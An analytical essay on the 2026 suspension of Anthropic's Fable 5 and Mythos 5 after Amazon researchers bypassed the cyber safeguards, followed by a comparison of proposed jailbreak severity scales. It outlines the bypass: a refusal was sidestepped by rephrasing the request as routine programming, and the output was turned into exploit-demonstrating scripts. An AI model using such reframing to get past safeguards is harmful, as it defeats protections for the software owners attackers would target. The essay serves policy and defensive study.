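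Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June. On the same day it gave Mythos 5, the version with looser safeguards, to a few vetted organisations. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* cites a source close to the company who says that Anthropic had told the government the planned release date several times and that officials had not objected.

Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already strained. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites *Washington Post* reporting that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic then added about 50 more. One of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked.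 Even so, the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

Amazon's researchers found a way round Fable 5's cyber safeguards within two days of the release, and Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the issue with White House officials. Sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that he did so on a call scheduled to discuss something else. The officials suggested that Jassy speak to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the cyber abilities of every developer's frontier models, not just Anthropic's.

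*Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026), a *Politico* report, gives a slightly different version. A person familiar with Amazon's discussions said that Jassy was responding to an administration request for feedback. According to Axios, at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning. The companies' names and what they reported are not public.

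On Friday morning, Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and other senior officials met to decide what to do. Officials then held three calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, the company needed a licence to give any foreign national, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality at such short notice, so it had switched off both models for everyone by about 10 p.m.

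### What Amazon's researchers found

Most of what outsiders know about the report comes from Anthropic and from Katie Moussouris, who received a copy from Anthropic. Moussouris runs Luta Security, a company that helps organisations handle reports of software flaws. She created the first bug bounties at Microsoft and the Pentagon and sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department, which issued the order.

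According to Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the researchers asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to look for security problems in open-source code with known flaws and in new code where they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused, but it helped when the researchers rephrased the request as a programmer might in ordinary work. They then turned the output into scripts for testing repairs, which took several more steps by hand.

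Anthropic wrote on 30 June that Fable 5 had identified a number of vulnerabilities and, in one case, produced code demonstrating how to exploit one. This demonstration may well be the same thing as Moussouris's test scripts, since programmers often check a repair by running code that triggers the flaw, and an attacker could start from the same code. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued on the night of the shutdown, does not mention the exploit and refers only to a small number of "previously known, minor vulnerabilities".

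Other descriptions made the finding sound worse than it was. By the end of June, the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) summarised press reports that the bypass opened up unrestricted cyber abilities, such as finding previously unknown flaws and writing working exploits. If Moussouris is right, the researchers tested the models only on flaws that were already public or that they had planted themselves. A model that finds those might also find unknown ones, but the experiment didn't show this.

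### The competing accounts

| | Administration officials | Anthropic and people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| Time to respond | Officials spent hours trying to persuade the company to pull the model | A call at 1 p.m. gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down |
| Reaching Amodei | Officials heard that he was at a wellness retreat | "Absolutely false"; he was on the phone within 75 minutes of the first request |
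| Evidence | The NSA had looked at Amazon's findings, and officials felt they had "proof" | Officials gave only verbal evidence and no details of the threat |
| Seriousness | The company was dismissive and refused to fix the jailbreak | The jailbreak was narrow, and other models could do the same |

The two sides' accounts of how much time Anthropic had could both be true. A 90-minute deadline set at 1 p.m. would have expired at 2:30, and the letter arrived almost three hours later, so Anthropic could have faced a short ultimatum and still spent the afternoon in talks. The accounts of earlier that day are harder to reconcile. An official told Axios that the talks took place "early Friday", while a person close to Anthropic told Cai and Haslett that officials first asked for Amodei around noon. Officials may have spoken to other staff before then.

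Anthropic's complaint that it got no details is only partly true. It had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order, and Amodei argued on the calls that the bypass was specific and much less dangerous than a universal jailbreak. The company could therefore respond to the technical finding but not to the government's reasoning, because nobody had explained why officials considered this finding a national security threat.

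Anthropic also could not have fixed the jailbreak in the time officials gave it. According to Herrera and Nolan, officials demanded that the company either fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. The eventual fix, a retrained classifier, took more than two weeks of work with the government and others, so on Friday afternoon the only realistic way to comply was to switch the models off.

Officials told *Politico*, in a remark repeated by IAPP, that the controls were "a last resort after begging them [Anthropic] for hours". Bessent told Amodei on a call that he was making a bad decision, according to Fortune (2026). A senior official told Lawrence (2026) that Anthropic's "recklessness" was to blame. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had paused access or moved to fix the problem. Anthropic had commercial reasons not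 to pause, since it had just launched its most important product and had filed for a stock market listing.

Amazon has said very little. A spokesperson said that "it's not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel on potential security risks" and that the company doesn't discuss the details. This is consistent with the account in which the administration asked first, but it doesn't show whether Jassy recommended or expected any action.

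Concern about China may also have contributed to the order. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter as saying that officials suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says officials never raised this when discussing the jailbreak. The suspicion would help explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which only vetted partners can use. Amazon's finding concerned the safeguards on the public model, and bypassing those would not give an outsider access to Mythos 5. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, denied that Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon played any part in the order.

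These disagreements reflected a difference in what the two sides were measuring. Anthropic asked what the jailbreak added to tools that anyone could already use, and found that it added nothing. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not pass the bar set by Mythos. On that view, GPT-5.5's ability to find the same flaws did not matter, because Fable 5 was Mythos with safeguards and someone had bypassed them.

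### Eighteen days offline

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks ended on Tuesday without an agreement. Officials reportedly insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which most experts consider impossible with current methods. More than a hundred security experts urged the government to rescind the order, according to Techzine. Others told CyberScoop that the research had not shown anyone reaching the dangerous new abilities that worried officials.

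On 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure could use the model again. The version with looser safeguards therefore came back first, while the public version remained unavailable. This order makes sense if the government cared mainly about who was using the model.

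Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, citing a new evaluation of the risk that they would fall into the wrong hands, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned the next day. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that, according to Lutnick's letter, which Reuters had seen, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Under the letter's terms, the department could restore the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

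The episode affected other developers before the controls ended. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal".

### Reproducing the result and blocking the technique

Anthropic ran the report's tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found. Anthropic tried the single exploit on eight models, and all of them produced the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model. Anthropic concluded that the technique had not exposed any of the abilities that distinguish Mythos from other models.

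The fact that less capable models could repeat the report's results is good evidence that those results gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence that the technique was harmless. If the flaws were easy enough for Haiku 4.5 to exploit, the experiment could not show what Fable 5 would do with harder ones. Outsiders would have learned more from a test of the same technique on a well-defended program whose flaws only a Mythos-class model can find. It would have shown whether Fable 5 would help, which would have given officials reason to worry, or whether another safeguard would stop it. Neither Anthropic nor the government has published such a test.

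Moussouris would probably answer that defenders need such help. She thinks removing the capability would make the model worse at repairing code, and that foreign and downloadable models will catch up within months anyway. The first claim seems right. How much the second matters depends on how much defenders can fix in those months. Anthropic gave Mythos to selected organisations first to allow time for such fixes.

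The company trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. It says that in the remaining cases the model may give some information, but not enough to help an attacker. The figure covers only that technique, so it is little evidence of how well the classifier would block others.

Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. It gave a figure for blocked attacks but none for these false alarms. Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* argues that the burden falls mainly on organisations that need help with security but will never qualify for Mythos. Moussouris also expects other American developers to make their safeguards too sensitive because they fear becoming the next target.

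According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tried both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI has made no known public statement about this, so the only account of the government's technical judgement comes from the company that benefits from it. If the account is accurate, it is awkward for the administration, because the praise covers the safeguards in place when Lutnick signed the order.

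No independent group is known to have tested Amazon's technique against the revised model. Two outside evaluations have measured how hard Fable 5 is to jailbreak overall, which was never really in dispute. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a study from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested four families of automated attack on Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 4.8, using 7,826 harmful requests. It counted an attack as a success only if at least four of five AI judges agreed. The security company F5 scored the revised Fable 5 at 98.01 on its own index.

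### The legal basis

The Commerce Department relied on two provisions. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a regulation about goods that might reach military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia. Under this regulation, the department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), can privately tell a company that it needs a licence by sending an "is informed" letter, which takes effect at once and needs no public consultation.

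The department also drew on the idea of a "deemed export", under which the law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as sending it to that person's home country. Lawfare called the government's legal framework "facially plausible" and thought it stronger than the one behind the Pentagon's action against Anthropic. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* adds that Commerce often sends such letters to semiconductor companies about particular customers, but a letter covering every foreigner in the world had no precedent.

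Lawyers mainly doubt that Anthropic exports anything when someone abroad types a question and gets an answer, because the user never receives the model's weights or code. Mayer Brown points to three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that industry has long relied on for the view that using software remotely is not an export. Congress is also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access and would be largely unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

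Commerce could reply that access to a model is nearly as good as a copy of it, because someone with access can ask the model huge numbers of questions and train another model on the answers, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unpersuasive because giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program is not a deemed export, even though an expert could work backwards from the program to its original code. It is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should count if the possibility of reverse engineering doesn't.

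Another problem is that the military intelligence rule concerns named countries, but the order also shut out Canadians and Britons. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' capabilities gave a factual basis for fearing foreign military use, but finds no precedent for basing a worldwide licence requirement on that fear. Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". The order may also face a free speech objection, since American courts have sometimes protected published computer code as speech.

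On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Lutnick withdrew it a week later, which may have left the court with nothing to decide, and no ruling is publicly known. The government can therefore use the same legal theory again, and developers have to plan as if it might hold up. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, suggested as much to Congress in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary path in the June executive order.

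### Anthropic's four commitments

When the controls ended, Anthropic published four commitments to the government.

| Commitment | What it includes | What has followed in public |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Earlier access for US agencies to models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help | No results published |
| Sharing information | Telling officials about significant jailbreaks and misuse, giving them new safeguards to test and threat reports before publication, joining the new vulnerability clearinghouse | The White House launched the clearinghouse by mid-July; Anthropic's part in it is not public |
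| Joint research | Dedicated teams, computing power and expertise for government priorities | No figures published |
| A common standard | Work with government and competitors on a voluntary standard for security and testing | A draft severity scale for jailbreaks |

The fourth commitment has produced the most public results. Anthropic published the draft scale soon after Fable 5 returned, along with a list of what its cyber classifiers are and are not meant to block. Fortune (2026) cited a *Financial Times* report that the government was working with leading developers on voluntary cyber standards. A company that met them could reasonably expect the government not to object to a release.

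Moussouris wrote about the clearinghouse in a post on 17 July. The clearinghouse doesn't handle jailbreaks, so it would not have taken Amazon's report even if it had existed a month earlier.

The other commitments are hard for outsiders to judge, partly because confidential testing and private warnings leave little public record. The promise of early access also covers only American agencies, so it did not apply to UK AISI when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1.

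Anthropic presents its commitments as cooperation, and some of them continue work that began two years earlier. But Lutnick kept the power to restore the controls if the company fell short, which makes the commitments much less voluntary than an ordinary testing agreement. The law firm Spencer Fane titled its 2026 piece *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*. Lutnick's wording also looks broader than Anthropic's. Anthropic offered to notify officials of "significant" jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, while Lutnick's letter, according to Sobhan's summary, covers any malicious activity. People try to misuse large AI services every day, so someone will have to decide which attempts are worth reporting.

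### The route the finding took

Amazon first told Anthropic, the developer, as coordinated disclosure recommends. It then told the government within two days of the model's release, before Anthropic had a fix. Software companies usually get months to fix a flaw before others are told, though a public model on the developer's own servers may justify a shorter wait.

The finding then passed through personal contacts from Jassy to the White House, then to the Treasury, and on to the NSA and the Commerce Department. Anthropic, which had first received the finding as a technical report, got a phone call on Friday about a "national security threat". How far the finding went depended heavily on who had made it. An independent researcher with the same result would have had no scheduled call with the White House, and might have waited weeks for a reply from anyone.

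It isn't clear that anyone in government reproduced the result before the order. A White House official said officials had run Amazon's findings past the NSA, which could mean anything from a full test to a quick reading. Kessler told Congress that the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was CAISI's function. He also said other departments had not reviewed the order, because a letter of this kind did not require it.

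If the permanent process for jailbreak reports that CNAS proposed on 26 June had existed two weeks earlier, Amazon and the five other companies would have sent their evidence to one office, which could have checked whether they were describing six problems or one. Testers could have run the same code through other models. Anthropic had already done some of this by Friday night, so the work takes only hours. The testers could then have tried the technique on harder targets, which was the most important test. Anthropic would have received the evidence in writing, with a deadline for its reply.

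Officials could also have considered milder steps. Fable 5 already routed suspicious cyber requests to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic might have routed a wider range of programming requests there for a few days while it trained a better classifier. Customers would have kept access to Fable 5, though it would have been a worse product.

A standing process might still have ended in a shutdown. Testers might have found that the technique worked on difficult code, and no technical review of a jailbreak would have settled the suspicions about China. But the government would then have had a finding to support the shutdown.

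### Whether the speed was justified

Officials had a reasonable case for acting within a day. Anthropic had said that Mythos-class models were too dangerous for general release, and only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from having full access to one. A respected company had reported a way around those safeguards, and others were calling officials too. The technique was simple, so attackers might find it at any moment. They could then collect flaws in banks' or hospitals' software over a weekend, and nobody could take that knowledge back, whereas a pause is relatively easy to reverse.

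Anthropic was also poorly placed to judge the finding impartially. Its arguments turned out to be good, but on Friday afternoon officials could not quickly tell them from the arguments any company would make to keep its main product on sale. Officials were sensible to ask for a voluntary pause first, and Anthropic could have agreed to one for a few days without accepting that the finding was serious.

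But this case supports only a short pause, and the shutdown lasted 18 days. Once testers had time to examine the report, urgency was no longer a reason to skip the checks. The order also cut off organisations that were using Mythos 5 to repair their own systems, and even American ones went without it for two weeks. Criminals could still use GPT-5.5 or a Chinese model. The published evidence doesn't justify a restriction this broad or this long, though the NSA may have had unpublished evidence.

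The government published no criteria, so other developers could not tell from the order which jailbreaks would lead to a shutdown. R Street, a free-market think tank, described the order as compulsory approval "with even less process than the voluntary framework it replaced". Jassy had said he was worried about all frontier models, but the government restricted only one company's.

The episode may also make people less willing to report. Employees at Amazon joked that their company had "snitched", according to one engineer there. A developer that finds a jailbreak affecting several companies' models now has to consider that warning officials could get its partner's product, or its own, taken off the market. A less scrupulous company might report a jailbreak to get a rival's product removed. The government needs early warnings from developers, and it is more likely to get them if developers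 know that someone will check a report before the government acts on it.

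## How the severity of a jailbreak is rated

In the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic called Amazon's finding a narrow jailbreak, while officials treated it as a national security threat. The two sides had no agreed definition of a serious jailbreak. Anthropic later wrote that developers have no common standard for deciding which findings to fix first, and that governments have none for deciding when to act.

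A shared scale would help most when a company describes a jailbreak to officials who haven't tested it. Officials could tell which of two companies had reported the more severe jailbreak, and a company that rated its own jailbreak as minor would have to give reasons that others could check. A severity rating wouldn't be enough to decide whether to restrict a model, since that also depends on who is likely to attack and on the downsides of the restriction.

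### The scale for software flaws

Security teams have rated software flaws on a common scale for nearly two decades. FIRST, an international association of security incident response teams, publishes the *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (CVSS), which turns a flaw's main technical characteristics into a number from 0 to 10. ProperSky's *What the 10 Means on a CVSS Score* lists the bands: a score up to 3.9 is low, 4.0 to 6.9 is medium, 7.0 to 8.9 is high, and 9.0 or more is critical.

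FIRST requires anyone who publishes a score to include a "vector string", a short code that shows how they derived the score. People who disagree with the score can then see which judgement they would change.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* explains that CVSS ignores whether attackers are using a flaw, whether they can reach the affected computer, and how much the owner depends on it. The essay cites research in which choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone worked no better than choosing at random. Another system, EPSS, therefore estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days. CISA has also stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS and now uses a decision method that accounts for more of the circumstances.

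### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it had started developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale covers only cyber jailbreaks and has four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | 0 if it adds nothing | 4 if the answers match an expert's work or greatly speed experts up, with severe consequences |
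| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on | 0 if it works on a single vulnerability | Works on many different targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How easily someone who knows the technique can turn it into an attack | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works with one prompt, or on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | 0 if it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Full score if it is public or very easy to find |

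Capability gain and ease of weaponization involve different skills. Capability gain depends on whether the model's answers would help someone who already knows how to hack, while ease of weaponization depends on how good the attacker has to be at prompting AI models. A jailbreak that takes an expert prompter all day but produces something no hacker could write alone would score high for capability gain and low for ease of weaponization.

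Wrong answers also lower the capability gain. If only an expert can tell which of the model's answers work, the attacker still needs the judgement that the model was supposed to replace.

The rater scores capability gain first. If it is zero, the scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, which Anthropic labels "None" or "Informational". Otherwise the rater adds the four scores and looks up the total in a table of cut-offs, which gives a provisional level. The levels above zero are CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it.

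Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives Anthropic's examples for the two ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack is CJS-4. A harmless demonstration of SQL injection, an old method of slipping commands into a website's database, is CJS-0 because common tutorials already teach it.

The rater can raise the provisional level but can't lower it. Anthropic gives three possible reasons for raising it:

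- The model has produced something dangerous enough to need a response by itself, such as a critical, hard-to-find flaw in widely used software.
- The developer has no way to block the jailbreak soon.
- The jailbreak becomes materially worse in combination with another unfixed finding.

Anthropic plans to use the scale to decide how quickly to respond. If attackers were using a jailbreak to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks, for example, the company would begin deploying preliminary defences as soon as it had confirmed the severity. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels 24 hours a day.

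### Log4Shell at two dates

The CJS rating of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, Anthropic's example from earlier, depends on the date. In December 2021 the capability gain is large, so the rater goes on to score the other three axes. If the technique finds only this flaw, its breadth is zero and the total may look modest. The rater could then raise the level because Log4Shell was a critical flaw in widely used software.

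Today the capability gain is zero, so the same finding is CJS-0. The other axes no longer matter, even if the jailbreak is public and works on the first try.

*Log4shell*, a paper from the NDSS security symposium, reports that the Log4Shell flaw had a CVSS rating of 10, the highest possible. That rating reflects the flaw's technical characteristics, such as letting an attacker run code on someone else's computer. A company that still runs the old software is as exposed to that danger as it was in 2021. A CJS-0 rating for the jailbreak means that attackers didn't need the jailbreak to find the flaw, not that the flaw is harmless.

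### A worked score

The researcher who jailbroke Heron, the invented model from earlier, got answers about 18 programs that control water pumps. Six answers identified real weaknesses, and older models that anyone can download also found four of them. A rater might score her finding as follows.

| Axis | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 1 | Two weaknesses are new, but an expert had to sort six correct answers from twelve wrong ones |
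| Breadth | 2 | The technique works on many programs, but only for one task in one industry |
| Ease of weaponization | 2 | The prompt usually works on the first try, but an attacker would still have to turn a weakness into an attack |
| Discoverability | 0 | She has told only the developer |
| **Total** | **5** | |

The developer would look up the total of 5 in Anthropic's table to get a provisional level, which it could then raise if, for example, thousands of waterworks used one of the two programs with new weaknesses.

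An official learns less from the total than from the separate scores. A useful notice would read "1, 2, 2, 0, compared with two downloadable models on 3 March", much like a CVSS score with its vector string. An official who knew of a third model that could find the remaining two weaknesses would then see that the first score was too high.

Suppose somebody posts the prompt on a forum in April. The discoverability score rises to its maximum and the total rises with it, although Heron hasn't changed. In June a free scanner appears that finds all six weaknesses. The capability gain falls to zero and the finding becomes CJS-0, even though more people than ever know the jailbreak. The developer would still have reason to fix it, because the same prompt might uncover weaknesses in other programs that the scanner would miss.

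### The CNAS axes and standing process

The think tank CNAS proposed its own axes a few days before Anthropic outlined its scale:

- **Universality**: whether the jailbreak works for one prompt, for many in one field, or for many across several fields.
- **Depth**: whether it works for a single exchange, a longer conversation, or a long task in which the model acts as an agent.
- **Unlocks**: how dangerous the resulting answers are, from minor or already available help to severe harm that would otherwise be out of reach.
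- **Diffusion**: how many people can obtain or reproduce it, from one sophisticated team to anyone who reads a published prompt.

CNAS describes these factors in words instead of scoring them and adding up the scores. Its rating of the Heron jailbreak would be a short description: the jailbreak worked on many prompts in one field but only in single exchanges, it mostly provided help that was already available, and it was known to one researcher and the developer.

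The most useful addition is depth, or how much of an attack the jailbroken model can carry out. An attacker who gets a model to answer one forbidden question must still do the rest of the work, while a jailbroken agent may do much of it itself. Anthropic's scale would capture some of this difference under capability gain or ease of weaponization, but a rater could easily miss it. A separate axis for depth could help officials follow an attack such as UK AISI's on Fable 5 as it moved from single exchanges to agent tasks.

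CNAS wants the government to rate jailbreaks as part of the permanent process it proposes for CAISI and the NSA. Their testers would try each reported attack and variants of it, then rate its severity on the four axes.

Outsiders would learn more about Fable 5 if the government tried variants of the technique in Amazon's report, because Anthropic's 99% figure for its new classifier covers only that technique. The government would also be less likely than a developer to play down a flaw in the developer's product.

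The response would depend on the rating. In mild cases the developer would fix the individual jailbreak. In more serious ones it might strengthen its safeguards generally, limit access to people whose identity it had checked, or withdraw the model from the public. Officials could also help likely victims strengthen their defences. CNAS sets no thresholds between these responses, so two officials could give a jailbreak the same ratings on all four axes and still disagree about whether to withdraw the model.

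### Adding unlike quantities

Heron's jailbreak scored 5 on Anthropic's scale. A jailbreak would also score 5 if it let experts do something severe and entirely new (4) through a single vulnerability (0), took considerable effort (1), and was known only to its finder (0). Most security officials would worry far more about the second one. Anthropic deals with such cases by letting a rater raise the level. This would probably work here, but it relies on the personal judgement that a common scale is supposed to reduce.

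Adding the scores does have a reasonable justification. The damage from a jailbreak depends roughly on how much it adds to each attack (G), how many targets it works on (B), how easily people can use it (E) and how many people can obtain it (D), all multiplied together. If each axis is logarithmic, so that every extra point multiplies the risk by a fixed amount, adding the scores amounts to multiplying these quantities:

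log(G × B × E × D) = log G + log B + log E + log D

For example, if each point tripled the risk, two extra points on any axis would multiply it by nine. Stopping at zero capability gain also fits this reasoning, because any number multiplied by zero is zero.

But this works only if one point multiplies the damage by the same amount on every axis. Anthropic describes only the final levels as exponential, and has published no evidence that an extra point for breadth increases the damage as much as an extra point for capability gain.

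A published formula can at least show which weights the designers chose. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* uses one to score jailbreaks from 0 to 10:

Score = 10 × (0.25 × vendors + 0.15 × models + 0.3 × subjects + 0.3 × danger)

The first three terms are the shares of AI companies, models and subjects on which the jailbreak works, and the last is how dangerous the answers are. A jailbreak scores 6.6 if it gets the most dangerous answers possible on every subject, but only from three of 31 models, all made by one of five companies. It scores 7.3 if it works on every model and every subject, but its answers are only a tenth as dangerous.

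That ranking seems wrong for preventing the worst attacks but makes more sense for finding techniques that the whole industry needs to fix. Anyone who disagrees can change the weights and recalculate.

| Question | Anthropic | CNAS | 0DIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the attacker get? | Capability gain | Unlocks | Danger of the answers |
| How much does it work on? | Breadth | Universality | Share of subjects |
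| Does it work on long tasks? | No separate axis | Depth | No separate term |
| How easy is it to use? | Ease of weaponization | Partly under diffusion | No separate term |
| Who can obtain it? | Discoverability | Diffusion | No separate term |
| How many models are vulnerable? | No separate axis | Part of the testing, not an axis | Shares of vendors and models |
| Result | Level from 0 to 4 | Description | Score from 0 to 10 |

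### Which tools to compare with

Capability gain matters more than any other axis in Anthropic's scale because a zero ends the scoring. The score depends on which existing tools the rater compares the model with. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) discusses this choice of baseline for risk assessments in general. A fixed baseline is clear and consistent, but it could put a careful developer at a disadvantage if others go ahead with weaker safeguards. A moving baseline reflects current conditions but can lead to "risk creep", in which risk rises gradually. The report leaves the choice open, while Anthropic's scale uses a moving baseline.

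Risk creep could happen with jailbreaks even if every rater were honest. Suppose five developers release slightly better models in turn, and someone jailbreaks each of them. Each jailbreak gets a low rating because it adds little to what the previous one offered. By the fifth, amateurs may be able to carry out attacks that needed an expert a year earlier, but no single rating would reflect that increase.

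One company's weak safeguards could also lower the severity ratings of jailbreaks of other companies' models. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* shows that an attacker can jailbreak Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cheaply, so a rater might reasonably count the jailbroken models as existing tools. Anthropic's list of existing tools includes scanners, public attack software and "comparable publicly deployed resources", but it doesn't make clear whether jailbroken models count.

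Anthropic uses a similar comparison to decide what to block. It wants Fable 5's classifiers to stop the model from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find. If many models can find a vulnerability, Anthropic considers it beneficial for Fable 5 to find and fix it too. Anthropic therefore has reason to block less and to rate jailbreaks as less severe as competitors' models improve.

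This is a good argument for using a moving baseline in an emergency, when a developer deciding whether to call engineers in at night needs to know what attackers would gain that day. But a moving baseline is a poor way to track danger over several years. A rater could serve both purposes by publishing two scores for capability gain, one against current tools and one against the tools available on a fixed date.

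Every rating also needs a date because it can rise or fall. This is especially important for Anthropic's discoverability axis, on which a jailbreak scores zero if a trusted reporter keeps it secret, even if it is easy to find. Secrecy doesn't make a jailbreak harder for others to discover. Amazon's researchers found theirs within two days, so another team could probably have done the same. FAR.AI's method is more objective because testers can estimate what it would cost to find a working jailbreak with known techniques.

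### Who does the rating

Developers already grade the reports from their bounties, and have a reason to grade them low. The rule against lowering a CJS level gives some protection, but only after the rater has scored the axes. A developer that wanted a low rating could choose comparison models generously and score capability gain as zero.

Honest raters could disagree at the same point. One might give Heron's jailbreak 1 for capability gain because it revealed two new weaknesses. Another might give it 0 because a competent hacker with an ordinary scanner would have found both within a week. The first rater's total would be 5, while the second would stop at CJS-0. On any other axis, a one-point disagreement changes the total by only one. There is no known public trial in which several people independently scored the same jailbreaks on the CJS scale, so nobody knows how often raters would disagree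 this way. Such a trial would be cheap, and the designers could use it to find which definitions need rewriting.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the CJS scale, partly because a jailbreak that gets the top grade from one developer may hardly interest another. They want other companies to join the work and extend it to other catastrophic risks. They also suggest that an independent expert hear appeals. Company leaders would have to approve any decision to overrule the expert, and the company would count those decisions in its published statistics. A company that repeatedly gave low grades would then damage its reputation.

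Extending the scale to biology would take more than changing the examples. A rater can check whether a cyber jailbreak adds anything by running a scanner or another model on the same code. But nobody can safely make a pathogen to find out whether a model's instructions are better than a textbook's, so the score for capability gain would depend much more on expert opinion.

Resilient Cyber's author doubts that a scale owned by AI companies will be widely trusted, and would prefer one from an independent body such as OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security. OWASP is developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities, AIVSS, which also covers problems such as data poisoning and misbehaving agents. The author is a founding member of the project and so has a stake in its success. But the other founding members include people from NIST, the NSA and CISA as well as Anthropic, Google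 and Microsoft, which gives AIVSS a broader base than a scale drafted mainly by companies.

The essay also points out that a jailbreak's danger depends on where a company has installed the model. A jailbroken customer service chatbot can do much less damage than a jailbroken agent that controls a company's servers, even if the technique is identical. The developer can't rate this for every customer, so each customer would have to adjust the rating to its own systems. The author expects that most won't, since few did so with CVSS.

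Anthropic accepts that any method of scoring jailbreaks will be imperfect, but argues that communicating approximate severity is still valuable. It has asked for criticism of the draft. Its argument is a fair reason to use the scale to start a conversation between a developer and a government, but it would do little to justify a rule that automatically restricted every model with a CJS-4 jailbreak.

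### The Frontier Model Forum's proposal

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a CVSS-style rating system. According to Ferreira, it grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and how easy they are to deploy, which correspond closely to three of Anthropic's axes.

The FMF's involvement could bring in more of the industry. In its own draft, Anthropic named Amazon, Microsoft and Google as partners, and the FMF also includes OpenAI and Meta. But members don't have to use a proposed scale, and xAI isn't a member. The scale would also need to cover more than cyber to be useful for the biological bounties that Anthropic and OpenAI run.

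If the members adopt a common scale, the FMF could include the number of shared jailbreaks at each severity level in its updates on information sharing. Readers could then see whether members are exchanging serious findings or mostly trivial ones.

### Whether governments use a scale

No government is publicly known to have adopted the CJS scale, the FMF's proposal or the CNAS axes. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House announced a framework for evaluating the capabilities of frontier models but decided not to release it. Officials may therefore have their own unpublished scale. If so, a company that reports a jailbreak can't tell how officials will rate it, and outside researchers can't learn which findings officials would consider urgent.

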